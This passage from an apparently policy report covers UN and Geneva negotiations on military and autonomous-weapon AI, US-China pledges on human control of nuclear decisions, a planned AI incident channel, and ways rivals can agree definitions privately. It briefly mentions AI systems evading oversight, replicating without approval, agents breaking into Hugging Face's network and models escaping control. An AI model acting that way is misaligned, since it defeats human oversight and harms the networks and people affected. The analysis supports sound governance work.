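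The 2025 resolution on nuclear weapons is more specific. As reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against it (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States), while China, India and Pakistan did not. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes the nuclear states' refusal to support the text as gravely dangerous.

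The votes against the resolution give rivals only weak evidence of a plan to automate nuclear war. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. States also had other reasons to object. The resolution covers whole systems, including the software that routes messages, and does not specify who would oversee them. It also looks forward to "the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which gives a nuclear power another reason to vote no.

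The Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The 2025 text, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), expresses concern about miscalculation and escalation but leaves the definition of an autonomous weapon to experts in Geneva. The 2026 resolution had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

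### Ten years of defining a weapon

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2016 they agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

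For years the group could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. In 2018 China proposed defining it as a weapon that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of circumstances, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban without giving up anything useful. Britain's armed forces used to reserve "autonomous" for machines that understood a commander's higher intent, and no such machine existed. The American definition, a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, was broad enough to include some defensive guns already on ships.

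These delegations understood each other, but they disagreed because a ban might follow, and a broad definition would then prohibit weapons that some of them owned or wanted. Their proposals also hinted at their military plans. China insisted that a weapon counts as autonomous only if it is impossible to stop, which suggested that it wanted to keep weapons it could recall.

The United States and Russia also argued that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. On that view, states need neither new rules nor a definition.

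In 2023 the parties gave the group the easier task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase that Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes from the mandate. Delegations could now describe a weapon without first deciding whether to ban it. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and kept revising it, but progress was still slow. With a year left, delegations were arguing about both the description of the weapon and the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records.

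The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) offers a "characterization" instead of a definition. It states that the characterization may change and that some types of system may later be excluded. The characterization covers weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set its target parameters beforehand.

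The draft then lists ways for people to stay in control, including limits on where a weapon may operate and on how long and how often it may attack, and the ability to deactivate it in time or have it destroy itself. States must also investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war, but only through internal mechanisms, and the draft does not require them to tell a country whose ship was hit.

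### The text of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of states at 128, and the United States, Russia and China were among them. Paragraph 25 now describes a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can choose and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

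In den Bosch explained on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the group understood this to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. The group had considered definitions based on purpose and rejected them. A ship's gun that its navy uses only against missiles would therefore probably count if it could also select and kill a pilot by itself.

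A state can accept this test without revealing its orders, which protects its doctrine. But deciding whether a particular drone qualifies requires knowing what the drone can do. Without inspections, each state will classify its own weapons and need not publish the results.

One exception seems to make the definition depend on orders, although it is supposed to rest on capability. In den Bosch distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category of targets within which the machine chooses. Officers who send the patrol drone against three boats they have identified might be using it outside the definition, but sending it against any missile boat it finds falls within the definition. The same drone can carry out both missions.

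In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds another gap in the definition. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors and software, the parts that find a target may differ from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to list the weapon's parts in advance. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and only avoided words that delegations understood differently, but Sari doubts that. If he is right, a state might have to treat part of its surveillance network as a weapon, and it would probably not want to discuss that network with a rival.

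Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the final text. The final version omits references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Most of these terms concern a system's internal workings. A state that accepted a duty to build predictable weapons could expect questions about its tests, so secrecy may have been one motive for the changes, along with a general dislike of new duties.

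A paragraph in the December draft stated that countries "shall refrain" from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened existing obligations. In den Bosch therefore removed the paragraph, as the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows.

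Governments also gave their own interpretations of the remaining text. Türkiye stated that it did not require constant human control, rule out functions that a person had authorised in advance, or oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its "specific forms and methods", according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria regretted the last-minute deletions but still wanted to use the text as a basis for negotiations. By then 76 states supported negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

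### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday, delegations had put brackets around its main terms. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, but nobody seemed sure what the term meant. At about two on Saturday morning, the text called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions" and "restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all three words. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions" and "restrictions" had been removed.

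The conference therefore decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks this gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to those two governments' opposition. Both had accepted a description of the weapon in September but refused in November to commit to negotiations on it.

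### Whether more rivals mean vaguer words

| Text | Behaviour it names | Who joined and who did not | Terms left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Issues of control" | 28 states and the EU, including the US and China | Control, intent |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Evading oversight, replicating without approval | 27 states and the EU; not China | Severe risk |
| Paris, 2025 | None | About 60 states, including China; not the US or Britain | Safe, trustworthy |
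| New Delhi, 2026 | None | More than 80 states, including the US and China | Trustworthy, robust |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "Unintended behavior" of deployed systems | Nearly 60 states; not China or Russia | Unintended, appropriate |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Few; mostly principles of human responsibility | 35 states; not the US or China | Responsibility |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | None, only effects such as escalation | 167 for; 5 against, including the US and Russia | Responsible use |
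| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Lack of human control and oversight | 118 for; 9 against, including the US and Russia | Control, oversight |
| Geneva experts, 2026 | None; describes a type of weapon | 128 states, including the US, Russia and China | "Operating together", control |

The AI summit statements are consistent with the suspicion that wording gets vaguer as more rivals join. The Seoul ministers' statement has the most precise description of a failure, and China is not a signatory. The statement with the most signatories describes no failure. The Political Declaration is also fairly precise, and neither of America's main rivals has joined it.

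But some texts don't fit the pattern of vague statements winning more support than detailed ones. The United States didn't sign the Paris statement, even though it was vague. The United States and Russia both voted against the UN resolution on military AI, even though it calls for very little. The Geneva text is the most important exception, because all three powers accepted a detailed description after disputing every phrase for years.

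The governments could accept the description because it creates no duty and covers a type of weapon without declaring any use of it a failure. When the same governments discussed what states must do, they deleted paragraphs or weakened the verbs. Nine texts are too few to prove a rule, but the obligation attached to a phrase seems to matter at least as much as the number of rivals negotiating it. Two governments that want an exact definition of a failure might therefore agree on the description first and argue about the duty to report it afterwards, though the second argument could last as long as the one in Geneva.

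### Cheap promises or a shared vocabulary

Sceptics give such statements little weight because governments can sign them without changing any of their systems, and nobody checks. By Fearon's reasoning, an announcement should not reassure a rival if making it requires no sacrifice. The states that matter most are also inconsistent in their support. The United States supported the UN text on military AI in 2024 and opposed its successor in 2025, and neither position required it to change any of its drones.

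Defenders reply that statements supply wording for later, more serious texts. The United States seems to believe this too, since it voted against the resolution in 2025 and warned that it could lead down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

The clearest case of a multilateral statement's wording entering binding law comes from Bletchley. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cites "international approaches" and repeats almost exactly the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The preamble imposes no duties itself, but it explains why the law regulates the most capable models. The EU's code of practice, which includes reporting rules for companies, followed in 2025. A phrase that China and the United States had both agreed to thus helped shape rules for companies within two years. Those rules bind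 companies that operate in Europe but do not cover the Chinese or American armed forces.

In 2020, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI required that people be able to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. NATO adopted nearly the same words in 2021, and the Political Declaration followed in 2023. By December 2025, the Geneva draft, which Russia and China were also negotiating, asked states to ensure that they could deactivate autonomous weapons "in a timely manner". The wording had changed by then, so the Pentagon's principles may not be its only source. Paragraph 25's description of an autonomous weapon also closely resembles the definition the Pentagon published in 2012.

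In both cases, one government published its own wording years before its rivals had to accept or reject it.

A commitment can narrow as states repeat it in later statements. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States put that wording into the first version of the Political Declaration and left it out of the second. The REAIM summit in Seoul restored it in September 2024, without China's support. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The earlier pledge may well have prepared the way for that agreement, but the new sentence leaves out "informing", and so doesn't cover the early-warning software that the 2022 wording would have covered.

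## What the United States and China have agreed since 2024

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed, in a single sentence, the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is narrower than earlier Western pledges, but because China accepted it, it is the closest test yet of whether rival states can agree to rule out an AI failure. In 2026 the two governments added an AI dialogue and promised to set up a channel for AI incidents. Washington also says the two countries' leaders reached an understanding about military decisions, but Beijing's published accounts of their meeting do not mention one.

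### The nuclear sentence of 2024

The presidents affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This rules out the failure in which a machine starts a nuclear war that no person has chosen. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) describes the underlying fear as national leaders letting a machine judge for them whether, or how, to start a nuclear war.

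ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* traces the idea to a 2022 review of US nuclear policy, which promised to keep "a human in the loop" in a passage on unintended escalation. After Britain and France joined the pledge, the United States worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China. The American pledge mentions the president and covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start. The sentence from Lima leaves out both the president and decisions to stop. Leaving out the president probably made it easier for China to accept, because nobody had to say who in Beijing gives the order, or who would give it if that person were dead.

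The sentence also doesn't mention targeting, or the warning systems that the Western pledges covered. If a president orders a nuclear strike and software picks the targets, a person has controlled the decision to use the weapons, but perhaps not how many cities to hit. "Human control" might even cover a leader telling a machine in advance to launch if an enemy destroys the capital.

The sentence does not cover conventional strikes or cyberattacks, although either could lead to nuclear use. Al-Sayed warns that an AI agent could hack into military networks already entangled with nuclear command. She adds that the 2022 American review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. If an agent entered such a network by mistake during a crisis, the victim's leader could take this for the start of a war and order a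 nuclear strike. That would be consistent with what the presidents agreed, because a person would have controlled the decision.

Neither side had to describe its command system to accept the sentence, because the sentence does not refer to any part of one. Every leader also wants what it requires anyway, since a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself would take away a leader's most important power. A state with AI throughout its command system could agree to the sentence as easily as a state with none, so the Americans learned very little from China's agreement about what China has built.

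The sentence still seems to stand after the change of US president. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said President Trump had not rescinded it, as far as anyone there knew. An Asia Society paper written as the new talks approached called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

### From Geneva to Beijing

According to Fudan University, the US and Chinese presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold a dialogue on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings reports that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, whereas the Fudan account mentions AI risks and global governance.

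The two sides probably wanted different things from the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China treated them as another way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Each meeting serves China's aim whatever the officials discuss, but the American aim requires the talks to settle something. Washington let the channel lapse when the Trump administration took over.

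Interest revived in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the model alarmed both governments, and that officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. There was also talk of a protocol on powerful models. But when China's foreign ministry described the result on 19 May, it mentioned only "constructive exchanges" and an agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

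Some Chinese experts wanted the dialogue to start small. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a scholar at Tsinghua University who called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow areas where both sides clearly share a risk. Her examples included communication about AI incidents and a dialogue on terminology. By the end of September, the governments had promised to communicate about AI incidents but had not been able to agree on a name for the technology.

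### Two versions of the September agreement

The AI talks resumed the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the incident channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

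Trump and Xi met from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both. The differences are small, and most of the wording matches, including the phrase about "risks and benefits", so officials evidently worked from a common text.

The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a dialogue, while Beijing wrote that they had agreed on its "establishment". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November 2026 and Beijing said "in" November, so a meeting in October would have fit only the American wording. Both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish the incident channel, not that it already existed.

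The two governments' texts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. Washington uses "super intelligence", or SI, to describe the subject of the dialogue and channel, while Beijing uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government continued to write "AI".

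The two texts may describe the same channel, because SI may simply be the American government's new name for AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of an "era of super intelligence".

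But researchers have long used "superintelligence" (SI) to mean systems far more capable than people, and patrol drones don't carry such systems. An official who read the term that way might decide that a drone firing on a fishing boat was not an "SI incident" and so not use the channel. The governments could remove the doubt by stating in writing that SI means AI, which would reveal nothing about their weapons.

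It is also unclear whether this channel covers drone incidents. China's foreign ministry announced a separate plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. An officer with a misfiring drone might be able to use either channel, or might find that the staff of each considered it the other's responsibility.

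### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the leaders met again, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between "our two systems".

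Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of that minimum. The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

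A day later, Bessent described something much more specific in an interview with CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

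These are three different rules. If a patrol drone decides by itself to fire on a fishing boat, it breaks the rule about "any military decisions". It probably doesn't break the rule about "major military actions", since one shot at one boat is unlikely to count as major. The rule about launching an operation is weaker still, because an officer could comply by ordering a fleet of drones to sea and leaving every later decision to them.

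A navy would have good reason to prefer "major", because a strict rule about "any" decision would forbid automatic missile defences. But governments would then have to define "major", and the definition each proposed would hint at which decisions it wanted machines to make alone. Bessent may have switched words only because he was speaking loosely in a television interview. If negotiators ever write the rule down, that wording will be among the hardest to settle.

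In all three versions, the promise is also only that people will be *involved*, which is weaker than promising human control or the "judgment" Bessent had spoken of ten days before.

### The Chinese account

China's published accounts do not confirm what Bessent said. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the only passage on AI is a remark by Xi that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

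In the Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) also report that Trump called for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". They use the ordinary Chinese word for AI for Xi's remarks and a literal translation of the American term for Trump's. In their account, the two sides made one general agreement, to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The sentence about human control is Xi's own view of what the countries should do.

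| Subject | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence" | AI |
| The dialogue, September | "Established" | Agreed on its "establishment" |
| The next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed to establish, for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish, for "AI incidents" |
| The role of people, Shenzhen | "Involved" | In "control" |
| Military use, Shenzhen | "Any military decisions", "major military actions", "major military operation" | Not mentioned |

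Xi's wording is stronger and broader than Bessent's, since it calls for control and applies to all AI. It is also much vaguer. It doesn't connect control to any particular act, so a foreign navy could not point to an incident and call it a breach.

China's silence is only weak evidence that the leaders made no such agreement. Governments choose what to publish about a summit, and Xinhua's English report omits Trump's remark about super intelligence, which its Chinese report includes. But Bessent had just returned from the trip and was describing what he considered one of its main achievements, so he had some reason to make a general exchange sound firmer than it was. Xi may have said that AI must stay under human control, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may have applied this to war, but nobody outside the room can tell.

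In practice, the silence matters more than what the two men said. Both presidents affirmed the 2024 sentence. If a Chinese drone autonomously attacked an American ship, Washington could quote Bessent, and Beijing could reply that it had never promised what he described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

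### The channel in early December

By early December the governments had said little publicly about the channel beyond its purpose. Bessent described it as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. On 17 November EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. Al-Sayed wrote the next day that the leaders still had to make the channel a reality, and the published accounts of Shenzhen do not report that they did.

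Bessent's short description leaves unclear whose models count. If somebody in a third country runs a Chinese model with public weights and it breaks into an American hospital's network, China might reasonably say that the model was no longer its own. The United States might still expect a call from China, or might not think to call China and ask.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date for it. IANS suggested in September that the promised "exchange" might be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the round took place and, according to Trump, the leaders left the definitions for later. The governments may instead have meant a separate session of officials, but neither Xinhua's reports from Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention one.

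Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters reports that tariff cuts and the trade truce remain to be settled at that meeting, so the two leaders will have less time for AI.

### Missing criteria and the price of attendance

Christopher LaRoche criticises the channel most directly, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the two countries share no criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no understanding of how to respond to one. One government could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. American and Chinese security experts described a similar danger before the September summit. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their warning that a government might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference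 with its nuclear command network was an attack.

Suppose an American AI agent gets into the control system of a Chinese power station. The company tells Washington, where an official must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. If she waits for more facts, Chinese engineers may find the agent first and wonder why nobody called. If she reports it immediately, her counterpart must decide whether to thank her, disconnect the station or alert the army. A working telephone line would not help either official make these decisions, so LaRoche is right that the criteria matter at least as much as the line.

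Another worry is that Beijing will demand concessions in return for taking part. China could attend the dialogue only as long as Washington relaxed its limits on chip exports, or it could stay away after an unrelated dispute. This is easier to do because the AI talks restarted inside trade negotiations and Bessent handles both tariffs and AI. Brookings lists chip controls and Chinese access to American models among the questions the two sides have yet to resolve.

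So far there is little sign that China has obtained such a concession. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Xi still met Trump and called for more communication about AI. That is encouraging, but Xi was hosting a large summit and had other reasons to want a friendly meeting. It is less clear whether a Chinese official would answer an alert in the week after new sanctions, and the record of the older hotlines is not reassuring.

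### The case for a vague start

Supporters of the channel accept that it is limited, but argue that the two governments need practice talking more than a perfect written agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued for a "habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis*, published hours before the White House released its account of the September summit. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable than friendship between two leaders would. The Geneva talks support his view, because nothing kept them going after the US administration changed.

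A channel may also force officials to do the work its founders skipped. Al-Sayed doubts the whole model, but she thinks short messages in a fixed format could make governments start thinking about the technical and organisational questions. Officials would have to decide who is on duty and what each box on the form should contain. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, expects cooperation to begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could slow even those.

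Vague wording also helps rivals keep secrets. A delegation has no reason to object to a draft trigger it has not seen, so the public texts of 2026 have revealed almost nothing about either side's systems. That will change once officials discuss whether a single shot from a drone is "major", or how soon a government must report an escaped model.

The two governments have also taken the steps in an awkward order, promising to warn each other of incidents before describing what counts as one. In Geneva, the experts on autonomous weapons agreed on a description first and left the duties for later. Washington and Beijing now face some pressure to finish, because a warning channel with no agreement on when to use it is more embarrassing than an unused definition. But the first serious incident may come before they agree on a definition, and two duty officers would then have to work one out while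 it was happening.

If the governments want a more exact agreement, nuclear weapons may still be the best subject for it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that agreement may be easier where AI meets nuclear weapons than on other AI or nuclear questions. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the institute doubts that the old treaty-based approach can work among three nuclear powers. The 2024 sentence fits its argument. The two governments agreed on those thirteen words even though they cannot agree on a name for AI, and the sentence concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither leader would want to hand over.

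## Drafting and checking shared definitions without opening the systems

American and Chinese officials still have to write down which AI failures deserve a warning, and each side could learn secrets from the clauses the other proposes or resists. Diplomats, scholars and cryptographers have methods that reduce this risk. Arms inspectors and computer scientists have also found ways to check some promises without seeing inside the weapon or the model.

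### The nuclear powers' glossary

Rivals can begin with a glossary, because defining a term does not prohibit anything. The five recognised nuclear powers, or P5, have published two editions of one. According to the foreword of the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), China coordinated the first edition, published in 2015. The five finished a new edition in 2021, with 60 new terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. Earlier, a committee of American and Chinese scientists had compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, which the US National Academies credit with leading to the governments' version.

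The 2015 edition disappointed some states without nuclear weapons. Hoell and Persbo (2020), in *Overcoming disunity*, report that it borrowed definitions from older glossaries and lacked disarmament terms. An official from one of the five told Hoell and Persbo that this criticism missed the point, because governments reaffirm an old definition when they adopt it.

The terms added in 2022 also mostly avoid doctrine. Only three concern strategic policy, while the rest cover matters such as reactors, fuel, accidents and inspections. One of the three, "nuclear declaratory policy", means a state's publicly announced policy on its nuclear forces, so governments with very different policies could all accept the definition. "Strategic stability" is much harder to define jointly. The PIR Center's *Assessing the role of nuclear P5 in ensuring strategic stability* (2022), an article by a graduate student,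 states that the five have no shared understanding of the term. Washington and Moscow defined it in 1990 as a balance of forces that gives neither side an incentive to strike first, while China uses it to mean political trust and respect between countries. By China's account, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but they may have meant different things by the term.

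The five discuss doctrine in a separate group, which Britain leads. In October 2019, having exchanged their doctrines in advance, they made short statements and asked each other questions. They later declined to give outsiders any example of a misunderstanding they had cleared up. Keeping doctrine in a separate group let them finish the glossary without settling their arguments about it. Negotiators on AI could likewise define "weights", "agent" and "uncrewed craft" in one group, and leave "authorised" and "decision to attack" to officers who meet in private. Agreeing on the first set of terms could at least establish whether "SI" means AI, though not who is responsible for a shot fired under standing orders.

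The foreword adds that the glossary has no legal status and commits nobody to anything. That made agreement easier, but it also lets a government drop a definition when it becomes inconvenient.

### Parallel glossaries

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. It had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The experts meet in neutral countries. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders.

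The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, a speaker said at a Brookings event (2025). They decided that each side would write its own glossary. The American one is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese one is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Neither side has to accept or reject the other's wording, so neither can infer anything from the other's objections. The differences between the glossaries are still useful. For example, the Chinese entry on weapons, unlike the American one, divides them into offensive and defensive. So if a patrol drone fired on a boat, one navy might think it mattered that the drone was guarding a harbour.

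The Americans define loss of control as a situation in which people are "unable to direct or oversee" an AI system. The word "oversee" makes the definition broad enough that it might cover the weeks before OpenAI stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Another American entry, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", covers a government's "intentional, accidental, or unauthorized" use of a military AI system when governments can't confidently tell whether the other side means to escalate. The definition would fit the two swarms that start shooting at each other, because nobody has to establish who authorised what. However, it depends on how confident governments are, which a rival can't observe.

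Parallel glossaries can still reveal a little information through the choice of terms. In Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms on AI risk and then each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The participants know which eleven terms they left undefined and may have guessed why.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says the dialogue laid the groundwork for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Brookings has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and American officials were seeking such a statement anyway. The claim is still plausible, because experts can try out a phrase on the other side before any government has to propose it, and a government that dislikes the phrase can say it never suggested it.

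Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to extend the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons, and suggests working out the definition and scope in Track II talks. Sun also proposes dividing nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps to find where AI creates particular risks. Experts could do this safely for an imaginary country, but doing it for their own countries would mean describing their nuclear command systems to each other.

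### Neutral drafts and invented cases

A neutral author can hide which state wanted a clause. Suppose diplomats from Singapore draft an agreement on AI failures, collect comments from each delegation in private, and then revise it. If the draft bans feeding false positions to uncrewed boats, neither side can infer that the other's boats are vulnerable, because neither side proposed the ban.

Objections are harder to hide when there are only two parties. If the ban disappears from the new version and the Chinese didn't object to it, they will know the Americans did. The Singaporeans could make this less certain by also rewriting clauses that nobody opposed. But they would know every objection, and both governments would have to trust them to keep the objections secret from everyone else, including Singapore's own intelligence service.

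An invented scenario lets delegations discuss a failure without saying what their own forces would do. For example, an imaginary navy's drone might fire on a drifting fishing boat under a standing order. If both delegations call this a failure, they can write that judgement into a clause. They should consider each scenario both as the drone's owner and as its victim, since a delegation that only defended the owner would raise suspicion about its own drones. The mediator should write the scenarios, because a delegation that arrived with a very detailed story about jammed drone swarms might seem to be describing something that had happened to it.

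Old crises can serve the same purpose. The Brookings article on nuclear war considers what an AI system might have done in three Cold War crises. In one, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer warning of five American missiles was false. In another, the Cuban missile crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on Soviet positions in Cuba. The article concludes from that case that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional strikes on nuclear weapons, which the 2024 sentence omits. Chinese and American experts can discuss Kennedy's choices without mentioning their own war plans, though Cold War history offers less guidance on swarms.

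### Comparing lists in secret

*Private set intersection* is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest to each other. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of two people finding out which contacts they share. The technology company Galois says it has demonstrated its version to US defence agencies as a way to check for conflicting operations without sharing their plans. Nobody seems to have proposed using the method to negotiate AI clauses, so the following example is only an illustration.

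States A and B each want to know which clauses both would sign.

1. They agree on a catalogue of ten clauses with fixed wording, and a public rule gives each clause a number.
2. Each state privately picks the five clauses it would sign, and chooses a secret number as its key.
3. Each state scrambles its five numbers with its key, shuffles them and sends them to the other.
4. Each state scrambles the numbers it has received with its own key as well, and returns them in the order they came.
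5. Each state compares the two sets of twice-scrambled numbers. A clause on both lists produces the same result in both sets, and each state remembers the order of its own numbers, so it knows which clause matched.

This works because the states can apply their keys in either order and get the same result. To scramble a number, a state raises it to the power of its key, divides by a fixed prime and keeps the remainder. Suppose the prime is 23, A's key is 3, B's key is 5, and the catalogue's first clause has the number 2. If A goes first, it gets 2³ = 8, and B then calculates 8⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16. If B goes first, it calculates 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9, and A then calculates 9³ = 729, which also leaves 16. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the keys. OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* explains this version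 of the method.

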